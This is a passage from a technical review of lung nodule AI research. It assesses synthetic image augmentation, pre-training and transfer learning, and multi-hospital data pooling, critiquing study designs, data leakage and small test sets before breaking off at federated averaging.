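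The largest reported gains for lung cancer come from *NodMAISI*, a December 2025 study from Duke University. The team started with MAISI-v2, a ready-made CT generator, and added a component that steers it with masks of the nodule and surrounding anatomy, training this component on scans from six collections. They then shrank the masks of LUNA25 nodules by up to half in volume and generated a new scan around each one. Halving the volume reduces a nodule's diameter from 10 mm to 7.9 mm. Keeping the original benign or malignant label is reasonable for a cancer, which was once smaller, but less so for a benign nodule that never grew.

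A classifier was then trained on all or part of the real LUNA25 training data, with or without a full-sized synthetic set. The table gives the classifier's average AUC on three other collections.

| Test collection | Training images | 100% of real data | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 (ratings) | Real only | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
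| LNDb (ratings) | Real only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DLCS (outcomes) | Real only | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The Duke collection, DLCS, is the most informative of the three because its labels record whether each nodule was cancer. Adding synthetic images to DLCS improved performance by 0.12 with a tenth of the real data and 0.07 with a fifth, but only 0.01 with half or all of it. A fifth of the real data plus the synthetic set did about as well as half of the real data alone.

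The runs with 10% of the data do not represent a hospital with only a tenth as many patients. The training portion of LUNA25 had 352 cancers, so a tenth is about 35. But the synthetic set was as large as the full real set and used the outlines and labels of nodules from all of LUNA25's training data. A hospital with 35 cancers could not have made it without someone else's labelled nodules.

The generator's training scans also included parts of all three test collections. The Duke test used all 2,487 nodules, about 1,600 of which were on scans in the generator's training set. The generator was trained without malignancy labels, so it could not have passed on which Duke nodules were cancers. But it could have learned what Duke's scans look like, so the test is not fully external.

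Results with the original MAISI-v2, without the Duke team's extra training, suggest that this overlap was not the main cause of the gains. With a tenth of the real data, its images raised the AUC on DLCS from 0.53 to 0.63, most of the way to 0.65. This is surprising because MAISI-v2 draws small nodules poorly. When the team tried to generate 43 nodules under 10 mm on another collection, a detector found only two in MAISI-v2's scans, 30 in NodMAISI's and all 43 in the real ones. If images missing so many nodules help nearly as much, realistic nodules may not explain most of the improvement.

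The networks trained on a tenth of the real data may have scored lower because they had barely trained. Their AUCs on LUNA16 ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, depending on which tenth they received, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 when the team added synthetic NodMAISI images. All the runs followed the same training schedule. If that means the same number of epochs, the runs with synthetic images had about eleven times as many weight updates. Training for longer on the real nodules would have tested this explanation.

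### Rare types of nodule

Kannan and colleagues used their generator to correct an imbalance between nodule types. Their training set had 1,838 solid nodules and 747 ground-glass ones but only 365 part-solid ones, so they added synthetic nodules until the three groups were equal. On real test nodules, the AUC for recognising the part-solid type rose from 0.750 to 0.831 at 20–30 mm and from 0.753 to 0.802 at 10–20 mm. At 6–10 mm it fell from 0.792 to 0.773, a difference well within chance. For these small nodules, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of "part-solid" calls that are correct against the share of part-solid nodules found, rose from 0.332 to 0.373. This rise was just significant at the 5% level, so the method may have helped a little there too.

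These scores measure how well the network recognises a nodule's type, not how well it recognises cancer. The test set had 65 part-solid nodules across the three size groups, or about 22 per group, and the significance tests compared repeated training runs rather than patients. The team set aside 390 nodules as patterns for the synthetic ones. Of these, 243 were solid, the same number as in the test set, and the paper does not say whether they are the same nodules. If they are, the synthetic training images may carry the shapes and densities of test nodules.

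The team also cut the real training data in steps from 100% to zero. Without synthetic images, the AUC for part-solid nodules fell from about 0.80 to 0.64 when a tenth of the data (about 36 part-solid nodules) remained, while recognition of solid and ground-glass nodules declined little. With the full synthetic set, the part-solid AUC stayed near 0.80 throughout, even with no real nodules in the classifier's training set.

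The generator behind that last result had learned from 2,950 real nodules, with the same number of each type as the classifier's full training set, so the result does not mean that real data are unnecessary. The experiment shows that a generator can capture most of what a classifier needs to tell nodule types apart. A hospital with few nodules might therefore benefit from a generator built elsewhere, although someone still has to collect and label the nodules used to train it.

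Kannan and colleagues used the Duke collection to classify malignancy. A network trained on it from scratch had an AUC of 0.569. Training first on nodule types raised this to 0.627, and balancing the types with synthetic nodules raised it to 0.671. Only the last step added synthetic images, and its gain of 0.044 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of ±0.051.

### Chest X-rays and outside test cases

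The clearest gains on images from other sources were in detecting nodules on chest X-rays. Goyal and colleagues, who work mainly at the Indian company Qure.ai, trained a diffusion model on 28,000 X-rays with nodules, and a detector on another 10,000 plus about 100,000 normal X-rays. When they added up to 10,000 synthetic nodules to the detector's training set, its AUC rose from 0.856 to 0.902 on the Japanese JSRT collection and from 0.901 to 0.932 on the American ChestX-ray14 collection. Neither collection had supplied training images for the diffusion model. On the company's own test images, where the AUC was already 0.971, it rose by only about 0.01.

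This supports the idea that a generator can pass on information from other patients, since the generator was trained on 28,000 nodules that the detector was not. But the team did not train the detector directly on those real nodules, which would have been simpler, since they already had the labels, and might have worked better. The experiment is most relevant to a developer who can obtain a generator but not the scans used to train it.

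Synthetic images may also reduce the number of real ones a developer needs. *Curriculum Learning with Synthetic Data for Enhanced Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2025) reports comparable accuracy with 57.8% fewer real X-rays. Its detector also trained on easy cases before hard ones, so the synthetic images may not account for the entire reduction.

### Realistic images and useful ones

Researchers who generate synthetic nodules often ask radiologists to tell them from real ones. In Goyal and colleagues' test, three radiologists judged 80% of the synthetic nodules and 90% of the real ones to be real. Kannan and colleagues asked one radiologist to sort 100 nodules on full scans, and the radiologist got 56 right, close to the result expected from guessing.

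Such tests are weak evidence of whether the images improve a CAD system. Jiang and Manem found that HA-GAN's nodules were closer to the real ones than the diffusion model's but less useful for training, probably because they were too similar to the nodules already in the training data. According to *Image Synthesis with Disentangled Attributes for Chest X-Ray Nodule Augmentation and Detection* (2022), the NODE21 contest used a more direct measure, comparing generators by how much they improved nodule detection.

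Synthetic images that look real to people can also contain traces left by the generator that a network detects easily. Wang and colleagues trained a network to separate real photographs from convincing synthetic ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time. If developers balance their classes by adding synthetic nodules that are all cancers, a classifier can lower its error by recognising the generator's traces, which no real patient's scan will have. Generating some benign nodules with the same software makes those traces a less reliable clue.

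## Experiments with transfer learning and pre-training

Transfer learning lets a developer reuse what a network has learned from other people's images without receiving the images. The developer takes a network already trained on another task (pre-training), keeps most of its weights, and adjusts them with a smaller set of labelled nodules (fine-tuning).

### Which layers the developer keeps

A network's early layers respond to edges and textures, which look similar in photographs and in scans of the liver or lung, while its later layers are more specific to the original task. Developers always replace the last layer because its outputs are the original categories, such as dog breeds, and don't include cancer. They can freeze the other layers, which keeps their weights fixed, or continue training them.

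*A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* tested TANGERINE, a chest CT network with 312 million weights, both with its pre-trained weights frozen and with all of them trainable. TANGERINE reduces a scan to 2,048 numbers. In the frozen version, the team trained only a small classifier on those numbers, with about 266,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the total. In the other version, every weight could change, but the step size for each layer was 0.75 times that of the layer above it. Over 24 layers, this shrinks the step size by a factor of 0.75²⁴, or about 0.001, so the weights in the lowest layers changed very little from their pre-trained values.

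A pre-trained network needs fewer labels because it has less left to learn. A network with random weights must learn to detect edges, recognise blood vessels and identify dangerous nodules from the same few dozen cancers. A pre-trained one already separates vessels from lung, so there are fewer accidental features it can fit. In the TANGERINE experiments, networks that started from random weights overfitted, with error falling on the training scans but staying flat or rising on the validation scans. TANGERINE reached its best validation score within 5 to 10 epochs.

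In the earlier rule AUC(*N*) = AUC∞ − *b*/*N*, freezing the pre-trained features makes *b* smaller because the classifier has less to estimate, but it can also lower the ceiling AUC∞ if those features leave out something that matters. On tasks drawn from collections used to pre-train TANGERINE, the frozen version usually came second only to the fully fine-tuned one, with the exception of cancer.

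### Four kinds of pre-training material

| Material | Example | Labels needed | Main weakness for lung nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures | Names of objects | Flat colour pictures with no anatomy |
| Labelled medical images | RadImageNet, about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images | Radiologists' findings | Mostly other organs |
| Labelled nodules | LUNA16, 888 scans | Nodule positions | Few scans, and the labels may follow different rules |
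| Unlabelled CT | 98,588 scans for TANGERINE | None | Nothing points the network to the nodules |

Pre-training on photographs is the cheapest choice because the trained networks are free to download. Pre-training on CT appears to work better when the network has to process whole volumes. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (Claessens, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier networks that were pre-trained on CT and outperformed both random and ImageNet initialization. One of them used only 11,467 small volumes around lesions.

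Learning from unlabelled scans is called self-supervision, because the scan itself supplies the right answers. TANGERINE's task was to fill in missing pieces:

1. The software resizes a scan to 256 × 256 × 256 elements and cuts it into 4,096 blocks of 16 × 16 × 16.
2. It hides 3,072 of the blocks, chosen at random, and gives the network the other 1,024.
3. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. A smaller part, the decoder, uses those lists to predict the brightness of every element in the scan.
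4. The error is the average squared difference between the true brightness *x* and the prediction *x̂*, and backpropagation adjusts the weights as usual:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose a blood vessel runs through a hidden block. On the network's brightness scale from 0 to 1, the vessel is about 0.62 and the surrounding lung about 0.18. A network that predicts plain lung everywhere has a squared error of 0.19 at each vessel element. If it learns to continue the vessel from the visible blocks on either side and predicts 0.57, the error drops to 0.0025. It has to learn how vessels and airways run to do this across thousands of scans. The developer then discards the decoder and fine-tunes the encoder.

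The same arithmetic suggests why the model learns less about nodules from this task. In the 300-slice scan from the first section, each block covers about 22 by 22 by 19 mm. An 8 mm nodule can fit completely inside one hidden block, where it fills about 120 of the 4,096 elements. The visible blocks then contain no sign of the nodule, so the model's best guess is plain lung. This may help explain why TANGERINE needed more labels for cancer than for early scarring. Its developers also acknowledge that shrinking the scans can lose fine detail.

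Another family of tasks compares two altered copies of the same image. The network must represent both copies with nearly the same list of numbers. Giving every image an identical list would also meet this requirement, so one method, VICReg, adds a penalty when the lists vary too little from image to image, and another when two numbers in the list carry the same information.

### The Korean three-hospital study

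Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Private Data Are Needed for Deep Learning*, ran an early controlled test of pre-training on labelled nodules. They collected CT scans of 515 patients, each with a single nodule of 7 to 30 mm, from three South Korean hospitals: 287 from Gangneung Asan, 181 from Kangwon National University and 47 from Hallym Sacred Heart. Pathologists had confirmed 360 of the nodules as cancers, but the detector, YOLOX, only had to find nodules on single slices. The team split the Gangneung and Kangwon patients by scan date, using the oldest 60% for training, the next 20% for validation and the newest 20% for testing. The Hallym patients served as an external test set.

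The first experiment compared detectors trained on LUNA16 with detectors trained on data from local patients. Each detector's score is its CPM, its average sensitivity at seven false-positive rates.

| Training data | Training patients | Gangneung test | Kangwon test | Hallym test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 | 712 | 0.889 | 0.934 | 0.763 |
| Gangneung | about 172 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.811 |
| Kangwon | about 109 | 0.872 | 0.940 | 0.856 |
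| Gangneung and Kangwon | about 281 | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.865 |

The detector trained on scans from the two other Korean hospitals, Kangwon and Gangneung, scored 0.865 at Hallym, which supplied no training data. The LUNA16 detector scored 0.763, a gap equivalent to about five of the 47 nodules, although it had learned from two and a half times as many patients. A detector trained on Kangwon's 109 patients also did better at Hallym than one trained on Gangneung's 172. Son and colleagues point to slice thickness, which was 3 mm at both Kangwon and Hallym but 5 mm at Gangneung. These results suggest that using similar scans for training helped more than using a larger number of them.

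Local origin was no guarantee, however. On Kangwon's patients the Gangneung detector did worse than the LUNA16 one, 0.884 against 0.934.

In the second experiment, the team trained the detector on all of LUNA16 first and then on local patients. Starting with LUNA16 raised most of the scores. It lowered them when the detector learned from Kangwon patients and was tested at Hallym, and slightly lowered them when it learned from 281 well-matched patients from both hospitals.

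The third experiment tested how many local patients are needed to reach that point. The team began with 20, ten from each hospital, and added 20 at a time. The pre-trained detector did well even on the smallest sets, where the detector without pre-training did very poorly. The two performed equally well at about 100 patients. A second detector, EfficientDet, gave similar results.

### What else differed between LUNA16 and the Korean scans

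The figure of 100 patients is a useful rough guide for nodule detection, but several things besides the number of patients varied in these experiments.

Korean experts checked a box around the nodule on every slice, whereas LUNA16 gives only a nodule's centre and diameter. If software turns these into boxes of the full diameter on each slice, an 8 mm nodule gets an 8 mm box even 3 mm from its centre, where the nodule is only 5.3 mm wide. The true box covers just 44% of the drawn one, so a detector that learns to draw such boxes fails a test that requires 50% overlap. At Hallym, average precision under that rule (the mAP50 measure from the YOLOv11 experiment) was 0.11 for the LUNA16 detector and 0.79 for the one trained on data from the two Korean hospitals. With a 10% overlap rule, the scores were 0.73 and 0.84. Most of the gap therefore came from box size, but the LUNA16 detector was still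 worse at finding nodules.

Slice thickness could explain Kangwon's success at Hallym, but it does not explain why the LUNA16 detector, which was trained on slices of 3 mm or less, did better on Gangneung's 5 mm slices than on Hallym's 3 mm ones.

Chance is harder to exclude because Son and colleagues ran every experiment with one random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the cases, and the test sets held only about 57, 36 and 47 patients. In the third experiment, the team also added the oldest scans first and tested on the newest, so each larger training set was closer in date to the test set. Some of the improvement between 20 and 100 patients may come from more recent scans. Repeating the experiment with random subsets and several seeds could easily move the crossover to 60 patients or 200.

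### Learning from 104 labelled nodules

In *L2GSSL*, Cheng and Chen (2026) report the largest recent gains from self-supervision, in nodule classification. They started with a network pre-trained on everyday photographs. They fine-tuned one version directly on LIDC-IDRI nodules and gave the others a round of self-supervision first, using LIDC-IDRI's images without the labels. Their own method, L2GSSL, applies the VICReg task twice, once to single slices and once to the whole volume, and stops the volume task from altering what the network learned about slices. The table gives the average AUC over five runs.

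| Pre-training after the photographs | 104 labelled nodules | 260 | 1,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.599 | 0.822 | 0.936 |
| SimSiam | 0.685 | 0.801 | 0.939 |
| VICReg on whole volumes | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| L2GSSL | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.940 |

L2GSSL raised the AUC by 0.27 with 104 labels but did not raise it with 1,040, where starting from a model pre-trained on photographs was ahead by 0.004. The Korean results showed the same pattern in a different task and with a different kind of pre-training. In both cases, the benefit was large when labels were very few and disappeared once there were enough. The crossover came at a larger number of labels here, somewhere between 260 and 1,040 nodules.

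Two well-known self-supervised methods that also compare altered copies, MoCo v2 and SimSiam, learned from the same unlabelled images but did about as well as no extra pre-training. One possible reason is that the software processed the slices in small groups to save memory, which may hurt methods that compare many images at once. Adding a common correction for unstable training did not solve the problem. A hospital that tries self-supervision on its archive may therefore gain a great deal or nothing, depending on which method it chooses, and it cannot easily test that choice without labels.

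The smallest runs used more than 104 labels because Cheng and Chen chose the best version of each network by its AUC on a labelled validation set. Of the study's 1,625 nodules, 585 were outside the full training set and available for validation and testing. A hospital with only 104 labelled nodules would have to take its validation cases from among them.

Because the labels were radiologists' ratings, an AUC of 0.92 from 104 nodules says little about what 104 proven outcomes would give.

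TANGERINE's tests used actual cancer diagnoses, but there were few of them. For cancer within a year of the scan, the training sets held 156 cancers from the British SUMMIT study, 45 from NLST and 38 from Duke. On SUMMIT, the network reached an AUC of 0.894 when trained with all the labels. The published interval for this AUC, 0.875 to 0.913, reflects only the variation between five training runs. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which accounts for the choice of test patients, gives roughly 0.85 to 0.94. With 40% of the labels, or about 62 cancers, the network's performance did not differ significantly from that of a rival pre-trained on tumour images and then trained on all 156 cancers. This result is encouraging, but a test set with 78 cancers is too small to detect a moderate difference.

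### How much the choice of pre-training matters

When developers have a few hundred labelled cancers or more, different kinds of pre-training tend to give similar results, and the test collection matters more. Tushar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible Benchmarking for Lung Nodule Detection and Malignancy Classification*, revised in February 2026, built a public comparison around the Duke collection, DLCS. For malignancy they compared five versions of a network:

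- a random start
- Models Genesis, which learned by repairing distorted CT images
- Med3D, which learned to outline organs and lesions on labelled scans
- a cancer foundation model, which had learned from images of tumours
- their own "warm start", which first learned from spots that a nodule detector had proposed, grouped by the detector's confidence

The warm start had an AUC of 0.71 on DLCS, 0.90 on LUNA16, 0.81 on NLST scans and 0.80 on LUNA25. It matched or beat the other forms of pre-training on all four datasets. Even equal performance matters, because the warm start needs no outside archive of scans and no large computer, only the output of a detector that the developer probably already has.

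Scores differed by up to 0.19 across collections, far more than the differences that papers on pre-training usually report. A system normally does best on the source it was developed on, but this one was developed on DLCS and scored lowest there. The most likely explanation is that the tests differ in difficulty, since LUNA16's malignancy labels are ratings, while DLCS records outcomes.

The detection results support the same conclusion as the Korean ones. On NLST scans, detectors trained on DLCS found 72% of the nodules at two false alarms per scan, and detectors trained on LUNA16 found 64%. The eight-point difference could be due either to DLCS's larger size (1,613 scans against 888) or to its similarity to NLST, since both come from American screening.

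Google's CT Foundation was pre-trained on 657,719 scans from three private American hospital groups, nearly seven times as many as TANGERINE, but TANGERINE predicted cancer better on the NLST and Duke scans. The comparison was uneven, because the TANGERINE team could adjust all of their own network's weights but could only train a small classifier on the output of Google's. More pre-training scans did help TANGERINE, as versions pre-trained on 40% or 10% of its archive scored lower than the full version. Variety also helped, as a version pre-trained on a mixed tenth of the archive recognised lung cancer in an unfamiliar collection better than one pre-trained on a similar number of scans from SUMMIT alone. On most other unfamiliar tasks, the two were about equal.

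*Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026) points out that most published comparisons of these networks with hand-designed features use only one type of classifier and one pair of patient groups, so changing either might reverse the rankings.

### Twenty pairs from a new hospital

A hospital that wants to adapt an existing system may have only a few dozen confirmed cases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with *M³Net*, a network that processes each nodule at three scales. They first trained it on LIDC-IDRI nodules labelled by radiologists' ratings, then fine-tuned it on 20 benign and 20 malignant nodules from a hospital in Hefei, China, where biopsy or surgery had confirmed most of the diagnoses. They mixed in 20 pairs from LIDC-IDRI to help the network retain its earlier training. M³Net correctly classified 84.2% of the hospital's other 184 nodules.

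| Network, after the same adaptation | Correct, of 184 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| M³Net | 155 | 0.880 |
| DINOv3 (photographs) | 151 | 0.884 |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 150 | 0.852 |
| 3DINO-ViT (3D medical scans) | 150 | 0.875 |
| NASLung (designed for nodules) | 150 | 0.885 |
| Plain 3D network | 149 | 0.878 |

M³Net led its closest rival by four nodules, but two of the rivals had a higher AUC. Two of the three DINO networks were pre-trained on photographs and the third on 3D medical scans, yet their results were within one nodule of each other and hardly better than a plain 3D network's. All of them had been trained on LIDC-IDRI's labelled nodules before the adaptation, which may have made their earlier training irrelevant.

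Li and colleagues do not report the network's score before fine-tuning on the 20 local pairs, so the pairs' contribution is unknown. Without them, the network might have classified 150 of the nodules correctly, or 110. The test may also be too easy, because some patients may have had nodules in both the fine-tuning and test sets. The 224 nodules came from only 97 people, and the team does not say that it kept patients, as well as nodules, separate. If it drew the 40 fine-tuning nodules at random, about one in four test nodules would come from a patient whose other nodule had been used, with its diagnosis, for fine-tuning.

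A single hospital could plausibly collect forty confirmed nodules. In the experiment, several quite different networks reached about 80% accuracy after starting from opinion-based labels. To learn whether adaptation produced that accuracy, a hospital would need to adapt the same network with 0, 10, 20 and 40 pairs and test each version on patients it had set aside beforehand.

### When pre-training has already seen the test scans

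Self-supervised pre-training uses no diagnoses, so developers may feel free to include the test patients' scans. This is a milder form of data leakage than training on those patients' labels, because the network cannot learn who has cancer. It can still learn how those particular scans look, an advantage it will not have with patients at a new hospital.

Cheng and Chen used LIDC-IDRI for both pre-training and testing. They split the labelled nodules by patient, but do not state whether the self-supervised round left out the test patients' images. Their external test avoids this possible overlap because it was run on LNDb, the Portuguese collection, which was not used in pre-training. They applied the networks fine-tuned on 260 nodules to LNDb without further training. L2GSSL's AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.814, while that of the network pre-trained only on photographs fell from 0.870 to 0.687,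 so L2GSSL's lead grew.

By contrast, VICReg on whole volumes beat the photograph start by 0.038 on LIDC-IDRI with 260 labels, but by only 0.014 on LNDb, well within the variation between runs. An improvement measured on the collection used for pre-training may therefore be weak evidence of improvement at other hospitals. *Lung Nodule-SSM* (2025) pre-trained a network on LUNA16 and reports an accuracy of 98.37%, but this figure can't be interpreted without a similar external test.

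TANGERINE's developers were more careful to separate pre-training and test data. They pre-trained on NLST scans from ten centres and tested on scans from 23 others. They also excluded the labelled SUMMIT scans and Duke's screening collection from pre-training. This separation will become harder as archives grow. Claessens and colleagues compared 11 CT foundation models on six tasks, including assessing malignancy in LUNA16 and DLCS. Their own model, pre-trained only on public CT collections, came first on four. Using public data makes the work easy to reproduce, but as networks train on more public scans, fewer public test sets remain that are certainly new to them.

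### Whether pre-training has ended the shortage

The TANGERINE paper describes a future for medical AI in which "innovation is no longer gated by annotation or computational infrastructure constraints". The evidence for this view is strongest where labels are scarcest. Starting from a model trained on LUNA16 made data from 20 Korean patients useful. L2GSSL with 104 labels came within 0.02 of its result with 1,040, and it kept part of its advantage on data from Portugal. For a small research group, these gains are larger than any that the augmentation methods in the previous section reliably produced.

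The gains from pre-training shrink quickly, though, at dataset sizes that developers can already reach. LUNA25's 555 malignant nodules are near the number at which the Radboud learning curve flattened, and at which the Korean and LIDC-IDRI experiments suggest that pre-training adds little. Pre-training also cannot supply the rare cancers that such a collection lacks. Without a labelled example of a cancer with an air-filled cyst, a network may represent the cyst well and still have no basis for associating it with cancer.

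Transfer learning and pre-training help least with testing, because researchers must still measure a network's accuracy on patients whose outcomes are known. Unlabelled CT scans do not reduce the number of such patients needed. TANGERINE was trained on 98,588 scans, but its NLST and Duke test sets contained 18 cancers each. If its true AUC on such a set were 0.85, the standard error would be about 0.06, so the measured value could easily fall anywhere between 0.74 and 0.96.

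## Experiments that combine data from several hospitals

Pooling labelled scans from several hospitals adds patients whose outcomes are known, which neither augmentation nor pre-training can do, but it also mixes scans and labels that different people made under different rules. *Radiomics analysis to predict pulmonary nodule malignancy using machine learning approaches* (Warkentin, Al-Sawaihey and colleagues, 2024) combines data from four North American screening studies: NLST, the Canadian PanCan study, one from Toronto and one from Pittsburgh. The pooled data include 16,797 nodules from 6,865 people, but only 513 are malignant.

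### What differs between sources

The four studies had different rules for recording nodules. NLST recorded non-calcified nodules of 4 mm or more, Toronto and Pittsburgh recorded them at any size, and PanCan's radiologists noted up to ten per person. NLST and Pittsburgh also did not record which nodule was the cancer, so the team inferred this partly from its own radiologist's suspicion. Because the model also relies on a nodule's appearance, these labels may make it look more accurate than it is.

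Other sources are harder to combine. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) points out that LIDC-IDRI provides malignancy ratings, while NLST provides biopsy results. Datasets can also follow different rules for outlining nodules. *NodMAISI* merges the LIDC-IDRI readers' outlines by keeping every pixel that any reader included. If four readers draw outlines 7, 8, 8 and 9 mm across around the same centre, the merged nodule is 9 mm across and has 42% more volume than an 8 mm one. A hospital with one reader per scan would usually record the same nodule as smaller.

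The images also differ between hospitals. *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) describes chest CT scans from six German university hospitals. The scanners came from four manufacturers, and the volume of one picture element ranged from 0.15 to 4.84 mm³, a 32-fold difference. Reconstruction settings, which control how the scanner's computer turns raw measurements into a picture, can make the same nodule's edge look sharp or smooth.

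Cancer rates also vary between datasets. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* reports 50% for LUNGx and 11% for the Duke patients with enough follow-up. If a network trained where half the cases are cancers correctly gives a nodule a score of 0.80, the odds of cancer are four to one. At Duke's rate, those odds are multiplied by 0.11/0.89, which makes the correct score 0.33. The AUC would not reveal the error, because correcting for the lower rate reduces every score without changing the ranking. In *Decoding pulmonary nodules*, an editorial on the four-study model, Jacobs (2024) asks whether such models need recalibration for new populations, and this arithmetic suggests that they often do.

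### Recognising the hospital instead of the cancer

Suppose hospital A supplies 90 cancers and 10 benign nodules, and hospital B supplies 10 cancers and 90 benign nodules. A network could ignore the nodules and recognise only the shape of A's scanner table. If it scores every scan from A at 0.9 and every scan from B at 0.1, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it scores every scan at 0.5. Training therefore pushes the weights towards this shortcut. The network has an AUC of 0.90 on new patients pooled from the same two hospitals, but only 0.50 within either hospital or at a third one.

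Real datasets can be almost as unbalanced. *Towards radiologist-level cancer risk assessment in CT lung screening using deep learning* (Trajanovski, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2018) used 3,410 NLST scans, 680 of them from people with cancer, and 3,174 scans from Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, only 56 of them with cancer. The share of cancers in the NLST scans was high because the team had left out many benign cases. They trained on NLST and tested on Lahey, which avoided the problem. If they had pooled the two and tested on the same mixture, a program that used only each scan's source would have had an AUC of 0.73.

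Developers can detect this shortcut by calculating the AUC separately within each hospital. They can prevent most of it by training on the same proportion of cancers from every hospital, so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. This works only if each hospital supplies enough malignant and benign nodules.

Cropping scans to the lungs removes the scanner table and other clues. *Virtual-Eyes* (2025) tested this on NLST scans, and its results suggest that a simple network had relied partly on the table, the patient's position and anatomy outside the chest. That network's AUC was only 0.57 before cropping, so it had little accuracy to lose. The risk program Sybil also did worse on cropped scans. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, rose from 0.092 to 0.145. But Sybil was trained on uncropped NLST scans, so the change in format could explain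 the decline even if Sybil had not relied on clues outside the lungs. Retraining it on cropped scans would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Harmonising images and labels

Harmonisation means making data from different sources more alike before training. The usual first step is to convert all scans to the same spacing, and Warkentin's team used 1 mm cubes. This prevents a nodule from looking flatter at one hospital than at another, but it can't restore detail. An 8 mm nodule crosses about two 5 mm slices. After conversion it crosses about eight slices, all calculated from the original two. The nodule stays blurred, and a network can still recognise the hospital by the blur.

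Statistical methods such as ComBat adjust measurements that software has already taken from the images, shifting and rescaling each hospital's values towards a common average and spread. This can remove differences caused by the scanner, but also some of those caused by disease. Suppose cancers have an average roughness of 6 and benign nodules 4 at both hospitals in the earlier example. Hospital A then averages 5.8 and the other 4.2, only because A has more cancers. Subtracting each hospital's average shrinks the average difference between cancers and benign nodules from 2 to 0.72. ComBat can avoid this by taking known diagnoses into account, but a new patient has no diagnosis yet.

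Labels are easy to convert to a common form. In *A Novel Deep Learning-Based (3D U-Net Model) Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection Tool*, Mahajan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned the marks from LUNA16 and from an Indian cancer centre into spheres with the recorded centre and diameter. But labels in the same form can still mean different things. A radiologist's rating cannot be converted into a biopsy result, so a developer who wants proven outcomes has to collect them or leave out the cases that lack them.

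### Pooled training against single-source training

Warkentin and colleagues' four-study model combined measurements of each nodule with facts such as age and smoking history. Its AUC was 0.93 (interval 0.90 to 0.96), against 0.87 for the Brock model, an older formula based on PanCan. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much pooling helped, because the new model also drew on hundreds of candidate measurements, while the Brock model uses nine. The team did not compare it with the same kind of model trained on one study.

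The test patients, who had 107 malignant nodules, were a random fifth of the patients in the same four studies, so no source was new to the model. Training on three studies and testing on the fourth would have measured performance at a new source. The team could have separated the effect of the number of cancers from the effect of the variety of sources by comparing a model trained on 100 cancers from one study with a model trained on 25 from each of the four.

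Mahajan and colleagues made a more direct comparison, for nodule detection. They trained one network on 176 scans from the cancer centre and another on those scans plus 710 from LUNA16, then tested both on 491 other scans from the centre. At 0.3 false alarms per scan, the first network found 4,696 of 5,669 nodules (83%) and the second found 5,079 (90%). The gain probably came more from having more data than from having more varied data. The combined training set had five times as many scans and more than twice as many nodules, and the added scans came from outside the centre that supplied the test scans. A network trained on 886 of the centre's own scans might have done even better.

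That test also differed from screening because about 92% of the nodules came from 249 patients who had at least seven each, and many of these patients probably had cancer that had spread to the lungs. The comparison shows that public scans can help a hospital that has few of its own, but it does not show that the detector will work elsewhere.

In a study of diagnosis, pooling data brought no consistent gain. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-learning-based robust federated learning for diagnosing lung adenocarcinoma and tuberculosis granulomas*, collected data on 1,026 patients from six Chinese institutions, grouped into five cohorts. Pathologists had diagnosed every nodule as either adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, or a lump caused by tuberculosis. The team trained a separate network on each cohort, then one network on all 610 training patients.

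| Cohort | Training patients | Share with cancer | Test patients | AUC, local training | AUC, pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 79% | 109 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 51 | 72% | 36 | 0.808 | 0.842 |
| 3 | 70 | 70% | 49 | 0.857 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 282 | 66% | 189 | 0.778 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 46 | 52% | 33 | 0.824 | 0.820 |

For the fifth cohort, pooling gave the network 13 times as many training patients without improving its AUC. With only 33 test patients, the interval around the AUC of 0.820 runs from 0.66 to 0.98, so the test could have missed a substantial gain or loss. Still, the pooled network scored lower in four of the five cohorts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the hospitals, which is plausible because the cancer rates alone differ enough that recognising an image's source hospital would help a network predict cancer.

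The Korean detection study in the previous section also found little benefit at a third hospital from adding a second source with thicker slices.

Like pre-training on public scans, pooling leaves fewer datasets for external testing. Li et al. (2025) note in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* that almost all the AI models they compared had trained at least partly on NLST.

### Federated training

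Hospitals that cannot share scans can train a network together by sharing its weights. This is called federated training, and the standard version works in rounds:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same network.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own scans, for example for one epoch.
3. Each hospital sends back the new weights but no scans.
4. The server averages the weights and sends out the result for the next round.

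The average usually gives larger hospitals more influence:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

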